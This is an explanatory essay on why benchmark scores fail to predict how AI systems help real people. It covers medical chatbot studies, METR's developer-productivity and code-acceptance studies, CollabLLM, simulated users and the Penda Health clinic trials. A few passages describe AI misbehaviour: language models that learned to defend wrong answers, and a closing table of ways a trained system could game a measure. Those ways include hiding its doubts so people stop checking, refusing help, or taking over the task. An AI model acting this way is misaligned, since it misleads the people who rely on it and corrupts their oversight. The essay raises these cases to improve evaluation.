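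To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those people mentioned further symptoms later. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but one got advice from the model to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

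People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

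The scoring may exaggerate this second loss. A response counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants also described symptoms they had read about rather than felt, and real patients might leave out different details.

Scores on exam questions would not have predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually beat the pass mark of 60 per cent. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got that scenario right. Tests with simulated patients also predicted users' results poorly.

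The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so these are not error rates for current models. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would get better results.

### When the answer format changes the score

A benchmark can also make a model look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 51.6 per cent of emergencies, based on 64 answers to 16 versions of four cases. The model had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions.

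*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models, without human participants, to see how much the answer format mattered. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care in 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it all 25 times when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when answering with a letter and in all 25 when writing freely. Two Claude models got every attempt right in both formats.

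Free text did not generally improve scores. On the 60 reference cases from the original study, six models scored 81.8 per cent with the exam-style prompt and 78.7 per cent with patient-style messages and free-text replies. On the four emergency cases, the share of advice that counted as not urgent enough rose from 17 to 50 per cent.

Part of that rise came from converting free-text answers into grades. In every free-text failure, the model had told the patient to be seen the same day, which the graders recorded as "within 24 to 48 hours" because it fell short of "emergency department now". In 60 per cent of the free-text answers to these cases, the model asked the patient to check or report something that would determine whether they should seek more urgent care. The patient could answer in a real conversation, but this test ended before they could do so.

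### What the clock and the developers said

In software, researchers can also measure how long people take to finish a task. Peng and colleagues found that programmers built a simple web server 56 per cent faster with AI. But that task was self-contained and came with automatic tests, much like a benchmark question.

METR's researchers studied AI use in real work instead. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), they recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, averaging about two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

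Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39 per cent saving, and those in machine learning predicted 38 per cent.

The developers reported their own times, but they did so task by task and usually recorded their screens. They were free to ignore the AI even when it was allowed, so they could have avoided much of the delay if they had known when it was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues warn that these were experts working on large, mature projects with high standards, and that AI may well help in other settings.

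The slowdown had probably disappeared by early 2026. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the original developers' time by an estimated 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. Both intervals include zero change.

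METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

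Suppose a developer has one 20-hour task that AI cuts to about two hours, and nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5 per cent. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer leaves the 20-hour task out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 5 per cent.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians from three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week without AI, even though the project hardly needed one.

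Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The respondents were also not a random sample, and only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

Developers' speed also depends on whether they can use what the AI writes. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers, the people who decide what gets added to a project, to review 296 changes that AI models had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

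Maintainers can disagree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted got an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores on average. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or did not fix the original problem.

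The models could not revise their work after a review, as a human contributor normally could. OpenAI notes that the original problems often arose from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, which a benchmark leaves out. With feedback or better instructions, the same models might have produced acceptable code. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, although they would normally require tests.

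METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the benchmark's tests, although some of those tests were faulty. METR checked 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected a valid solution. Correcting for this hardly changed the results.

### Six kinds of omission

A test that gives the model the full question doesn't measure communication. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes some of the resulting failures to training. It argues that learning to continue a text doesn't teach a model to notice missing information, so a medical model may know which question to ask but have no objective that makes it ask. This can't be true of every reply, since the newer models in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study often told patients to check or report something. Designers could also reward a model for asking.

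Benchmark scores don't measure reliance, meaning which of a system's answers people accept. Suppose one assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and its users accept 70 per cent of its correct answers and fix 20 per cent of its mistakes. The users are then right 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 65 per cent of the time. Another assistant is right 80 per cent of the time but explains its answers better, so its users accept 90 per cent of the correct ones. If they fix the same share of its mistakes, they are right 76 per cent of the time. Professionals have this problem too. Bean and colleagues cite research in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

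The effort of using an assistant includes the time people spend writing requests, waiting and checking the results. If an assistant cuts the time needed to write a program from 60 minutes to 30 but adds 40 minutes of checking, the job takes ten minutes longer. A benchmark that scores only the finished program records a success whether or not the assistant saved time.

The tests don't check some aspects of code quality, such as the verbosity of the code that maintainers rejected. A confusing program mainly makes work harder for whoever has to change it later.

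A single session doesn't show how a system affects people over time. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment designed to look for such effects. The researchers randomly gave some outpatients access to a medical chatbot in June and early July 2025, then compared how patients used outpatient care from October to December. People's habits can also change. One developer in METR's follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

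An average doesn't show how users differ. If an assistant saves beginners 20 minutes and slows experts down by 20, the average effect in a group with equal numbers of each is zero. Becker and colleagues report that earlier studies tended to find larger benefits for less experienced workers. A company therefore can't use the slowdown they measured among experts to predict what would happen to its new recruits.

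### What benchmarks are still good for

Benchmarks remain the cheapest way to compare models. At $150 an hour, METR's 2025 trial would have cost about $74,000 in developers' time alone, and METR began another trial within months to test newer tools. A program can run the same benchmark questions on a new model the day it is released. It can also repeat the test with small changes, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues did when they tried four formats on 60 cases. Doing the same with patients would have required thousands of consultations.

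Benchmark comparisons between models are informative even when the scores overstate how useful a model is. GPT-4o stayed ahead of Llama when people used them, though by a much smaller margin. METR says its merge study is no reason to stop comparing models on benchmarks. The study gives only weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers is improving more slowly than test scores, and the difference was not statistically significant among models that were the best when they were released.

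A low score can also rule a model out. If a model can't translate a sentence into Welsh under ideal conditions, a user who gives it half the sentence won't get a good translation. But this only works if the test lets the model show what it can do. Anyone who saw only the letter answers in the asthma case would have concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't recognise the emergency, although it did so every time it was allowed to write a sentence.

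## How can designers bring the person into training and testing?

The most direct way to put a partner's experience into training is to charge the agent for behaviour that people dislike. Suppose one Hanabi policy averages 20 points and 3 baffling moves a game, and another averages 18 points and 0.5 baffling moves. If each baffling move costs λ points, the policies are worth:

- first policy: 20 − 3λ
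- second policy: 18 − 0.5λ

The two policies score the same when 2.5λ = 2, so the second scores higher once the penalty λ exceeds 0.8 points per move. With a penalty of 0.5, the first policy still scores higher, by 18.5 to 17.75, and the partner faces the same three baffling moves.

Penalising moves that baffle people requires a way to count them. A player could press a button whenever a move made no sense, but people can't do this for an agent that trains for billions of steps. A program can count something narrower, such as discards of a card that the agent has enough information to identify as playable, which people disliked in Siu and colleagues' larger study. But competent agents rarely make this mistake, so a penalty for it would change little, and it wouldn't apply to moves that baffle people for other reasons.

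A large penalty also rewards timid play, because an agent that gives almost no hints is unlikely to give a baffling one. If such an agent scored 5 points a game with no baffling moves, it would beat both of the other agents once the penalty exceeded 26 points.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

Designers also add terms to a reward to speed up learning. A hint in Hanabi earns nothing until the partner plays the card, so an agent needs many games to connect the two. Potential-based shaping pays part of the reward early. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, for how promising the state looks. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

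F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If γ = 1 and the potential is 0.5 for each playable card the partner knows about, a good hint raises the potential from 0 to 0.5, so it earns 0.5 at once. When the partner plays the card, the potential drops back to 0, and the play earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Together the two moves still earn 1.

Over a whole game, the extra terms add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

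Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If a finished game has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent can't affect because it depends only on the starting position. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form never changes which policy is best, and that any other form of bonus can change it in some environments.

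Because of the same guarantee, designers can't use shaping to express a preference about how an agent behaves. Suppose a designer sets the potential to minus the number of baffling moves so far. Each baffling move would subtract a point when it happened, but the potential would return to 0 at the end of the game, and a policy with three baffling moves would get its three points back. The preference has to change which policy is best, so it must go into the objective itself, as the penalty λ does.

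### Rewarding the whole conversation

RLHF usually scores a language model one reply at a time. This puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because a question on its own solves nothing. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by the conversation it leads to:

1. The model writes a possible reply at some point in a conversation.
2. A second language model plays a user with a particular goal, and the conversation runs on for a few turns.
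3. The training code scores the result. It averages the scores of several such continuations to get the reward for the reply.
4. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

The score for a conversation is:

task success − length penalty + judge's rating

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1. A judge model rates how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1.

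In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model guessed that the user wanted everything in lower case with common words removed, while CollabLLM asked what the user needed. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the guess, which looked more complete. A score based only on the code gave both replies zero, because one had the wrong code and the other had none. When the simulation ran two turns ahead, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to code that passed every test.

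The formula can still score a failed conversation above a successful one. A short, lively conversation that fails could score 0 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, while a long, dull one that succeeds could score 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an AI assistant. They report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent. People finished 10.4 per cent faster with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and 15.6 per cent faster than with the untrained model when it was told to ask questions. Telling the untrained model to ask questions therefore slowed people down by about 6 per cent, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same ones.

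Everyone in the study had to have at least eight exchanges with the assistant, which suits a model that asks questions. Someone who wants one quick answer might like it less. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3 per cent for the untrained model. But it answered only 72.3 per cent of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4 per cent. If an unnecessary question is as bad as a missing one, and a is the share of questions that are ambiguous, CollabLLM does better when:

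36.6a > 18.1(1 − a), which gives a > 0.33

So when fewer than a third of a person's questions are ambiguous, the untrained model more often makes the better choice between asking for clarification and answering.

### Who plays the user

The simulated user in CollabLLM was a language model instructed to act like a person. Chang and colleagues tested how well such a simulator predicts what real people achieve. They gave it questions from their ChatBench study, let it chat with GPT-4o or Llama, and compared its accuracy on each question with the participants' accuracy. They also fine-tuned a version of the simulator on participants' real conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159.

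| What predicted people's accuracy | Correlation for GPT-4o users | Correlation for Llama users |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot alone, in free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user with instructions only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning raised the correlation by more than 20 points for both chatbots. But the simulator with instructions only was a worse guide than testing the chatbot alone. It didn't make the mistakes that people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. Even the fine-tuned simulator beat the chatbot-only test by just 0.04 for Llama. It also needed thousands of real conversations for training. Chang and colleagues tested it on the same two chatbots that had produced those conversations, so it may be worse at predicting how people would use a new one.

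Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, warn that simulated users probably underrepresent people's biases, fatigue, emotions and variety. They recommend using simulated users for early screening and real participants for the tests that matter. Bean and colleagues' medical study supports this caution, since its simulated patients predicted real users' results poorly.

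A simulator needs to be more realistic for training than for testing, because the policy adapts to whatever the simulator rewards. If simulated users never tire of questions, for example, training does not discourage the policy from asking too many.

### Letting the person set the weights

Designers can also leave the trade-off open until somebody uses the system. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, call their version Behavior Shaping. Their agent plays Overcooked, where it earns the usual reward for each dish the team delivers, plus:

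ω₁ × (its own deliveries) + ω₂ × (onions it puts in a pot) + ω₃ × (dishes it plates)

Each training game uses new random weights, which the policy receives as part of its input, so a single policy learns many styles of play. After training, a person can set a job's weight to −1 to discourage it, 1 to encourage it, or 0 to leave it neutral. This is close to what Vamplew and colleagues wanted from separate rewards, since the person affected chooses the trade-off and can change it without retraining.

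In the first experiment, the researchers hid the controls and set all the weights to 0. The 59 participants scored higher with this agent than with an ordinary self-play agent in four of the five kitchens, and mostly preferred it in those four. In the fifth kitchen, only one of the two cooks could do the jobs that the weights affected, so changing the weights gave the other cook little useful variety.

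The second experiment had 116 participants, who earned a bonus for each dish. They played with a partner whose settings they could control, one whose settings they could see but not change, and one with hidden settings. The table compares ratings of the first two partners with ratings of the third, on a 21-step scale and adjusted for score. The last row shows how much ratings rose with each extra dish.

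| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible settings | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Settings the person controls | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

People rated the partner as more predictable when they could see the settings, but the effects on their ratings of its effectiveness and how enjoyable it was could be due to chance. Those two ratings clearly rose only when people chose the settings themselves. Choosing the settings added slightly more to enjoyment than an extra dish did.

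In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although a different setting scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value predictability over points. A simpler explanation is that many participants probably didn't know which setting scored best. Two jobs with three levels each give nine possible settings, and participants had only three rounds in each kitchen to try them before choosing.

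The method only covers behaviours that a designer has thought of in advance. The feeling of control would also be a poor target, because a slider that does very little might still increase it.

### Written rules around a learned policy

Designers can also leave the reward alone and block certain moves. A filter sets the probability of a forbidden move to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose a Hanabi policy gives a probability of 0.5 to a hint, 0.3 to discarding a card it knows is playable, and 0.2 to playing that card. If a filter bans the discard, the probability of the hint rises to 0.71 and that of playing the card to 0.29.

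A filter only removes options, so it can't raise the best possible score. It doesn't lower that score if the best policy never uses the blocked moves, and it can improve a weaker policy by removing its blunders. A broader ban is more likely to block good moves. For example, a rule against any move that experts find strange would have blocked AlphaGo's move 37. If the agent trained without the filter, its other habits may depend on the blocked moves, so designers may have to train it again with the filter in place.

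A hard constraint sets a limit and asks for the highest score within it. Take the two policies from the start of this section and allow an average of one baffling move a game. The best mixture uses the 20-point policy in one game out of five:

- baffling moves: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1
- points: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 18 = 18.4

The limit lowers the average score per game by 1.6 points compared with always using the 20-point policy. The partner also faces three baffling moves every fifth game, which a limit on each separate game would prevent.

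### Reasons for a strange move

After their 2021 Hanabi experiment, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory planned to spend the next year on explanations. Ross Allen imagined rerunning the experiment and letting players ask the agent why it had made a puzzling move. The hypothesis was that a player who heard the reason would accept the move as odd but sensible and trust the agent, even though its decisions hadn't changed. In a 2025 follow-up, Siu and colleagues instead predicted people's ratings from how an agent plays.

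The explanations should make people trust an agent's good moves more and its bad moves less, so higher trust alone wouldn't show that they worked. Suppose a player accepts half of an agent's strange moves, whether good or bad, and with explanations accepts 90 per cent of both kinds. The player trusts the agent more but is no better at telling good moves from bad ones. A fair test would therefore include explanations of bad moves.

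Trust would be an even worse reward, because an agent could gain it by learning to defend bad moves, just as Wen and colleagues' language models learned to defend wrong answers.

### An assistant in 15 clinics

The same model can help or harm depending on the role it plays in the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Chan (2024) on creative work. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on what they had written. But when the model did most of the writing, experts did worse because they anchored on its version.

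Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had to work out where a software assistant would fit into its clinicians' work. In 2019 it began building decision trees for some common conditions into its patient-record software. Together with other quality work, these raised adherence to guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). But the trees covered only a small part of the conditions clinicians see. In 2024 Penda added a language model that gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored good advice.

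The 2025 version, AI Consult, ran GPT-4o automatically each time a clinician finished a section of the patient's record. It showed a green tick if it found no problem and a yellow bell for moderate concerns. Serious concerns triggered a red pop-up, which the clinician had to acknowledge but could overrule.

Several details came from watching people work. Penda first considered checking the record when a patient left for the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to take back. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda also found that speed mattered more than the extra ability of slower reasoning models, so it chose a fast model.

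From January to April 2025, a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics had access to the tool. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main period, which began in March, errors fell by 32 per cent in taking the patient's history, 10 per cent in ordering tests, 16 per cent in diagnosis and 13 per cent in treatment. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. This implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 per cent.

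The tool had much less effect at first. Every alert came with a reason and a suggested action, yet in the first month clinicians left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent, against 40 per cent among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda had also made the software faster, so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

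OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model, chose the doctors who rated the records, and helped analyse and report the results. The doctors didn't know about the tool, which limits the scope for bias. But both they and AI Consult judged the written record, so a clinician who gave the same care and wrote better notes could have received better ratings from both.

The rate of unresolved alerts has the same weakness. It was a reasonable measure of quality in the study, since doctors found diagnostic errors in 46 per cent of visits with an unresolved red alert for diagnosis and 21 per cent of those that ended in green. But once clinicians know managers rank them on it, some may reword a note until the alert disappears.

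### What happened to the patients

On follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested almost the same tool in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, measuring how often treatment failed within 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026).

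Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the 4,654 whose clinicians didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Since the interval includes 1, the trial doesn't show that the tool prevented failures. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, despite the adjusted result, because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other.

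Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans significantly higher. Better records may lead to better health, but this trial was too small to detect a modest effect. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, two standard errors on the difference between the groups come to about 0.6 percentage points, so a one-fifth reduction in failures, or 0.4 points, would usually have gone undetected.

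Agweyu and colleagues also offered no extra incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and found 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in another 57 per cent.

### Scoring the pair

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, want researchers to use more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that these tests would encourage developers to build AI that helps people instead of replacing them, and would measure qualities such as helpfulness directly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says on its project page that it is still preparing its own centaur evaluations.

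The obvious objection to involving people is cost. Kulveit and colleagues, who make a similar proposal, suggest that developers use ordinary benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users while they refine a design, and real participants when a system is close to release. In Siu and colleagues' 2021 Hanabi experiment, the learned agent didn't significantly improve scores and frustrated many players, a problem that tests without people had missed. Kulveit and colleagues strangely cite this experiment as an example of creative breakthroughs between people and AI.

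A joint score doesn't by itself favour systems that help people. If the AI does the whole task and the person clicks "accept", the pair scores as well as the AI alone. Researchers also need to test the person and the AI separately. Suppose the person gets 50 per cent of questions right, the AI gets 80 per cent and the pair gets 76 per cent. The person does 26 points better with the AI, but the pair does 4 points worse than the AI alone.

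Rewarding developers for how far the pair outscores its better member could encourage them to use a weaker system. For example, they could replace the current system with one that gets 60 per cent alone and 70 per cent with the person. The measured benefit would rise from −4 to +10 percentage points, even though the pair would get fewer questions right.

### When a measure becomes a target

Other measures can go wrong in similar ways once a developer trains on them:

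| Measure | What it can reveal | How a system could raise its score without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, before and after months of use | Whether people gain or lose skill | Refuse help, so that people have to practise |
| System alone | What the model can do with the full question | Memorise the test |
| Both together | Whether the system's ability reaches the person | Take over and leave the person nothing to decide |
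| Effort, including time spent checking | Whether the help is worth the trouble | Hide doubts, so that people stop checking |
| Calibrated trust: how often people accept right and wrong answers | Whether people know when to rely on the system | Make its wrong answers absurd, so that people reject them |
| Later outcomes | Whether anyone is better off | Turn away difficult cases |

Later outcomes are probably the hardest of these to fake, but they make a slow and uninformative reward. If each of the 8,192 answers in one round of DAPO training were advice about a different patient at Penda, the developers would wait 14 days for the results. About 160 treatments would fail, and the data would not show which failures the advice had caused.

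Effort and trust are quicker to measure, though researchers usually need surveys or trained observers to do it well. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these methods don't scale to a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. A program could estimate trust from a log, for instance from how often people edit an answer. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers must check that such a signal measures what it is meant to before optimising it. But the check covers only systems that haven't yet trained on the signal. After training, people may edit less because the answers have improved, or because the system has learned to write answers that are tedious to edit.

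Designers can keep a measure reliable for testing by leaving it out of the reward. OpenAI included thumbs-ups in the reward for its GPT-4o update. Designers could train Dana's robot on finished shelves and on how often it interrupts her, then ask her whether she would have it back next week. If they later trained the robot to get a yes, they would need a different question for the test.
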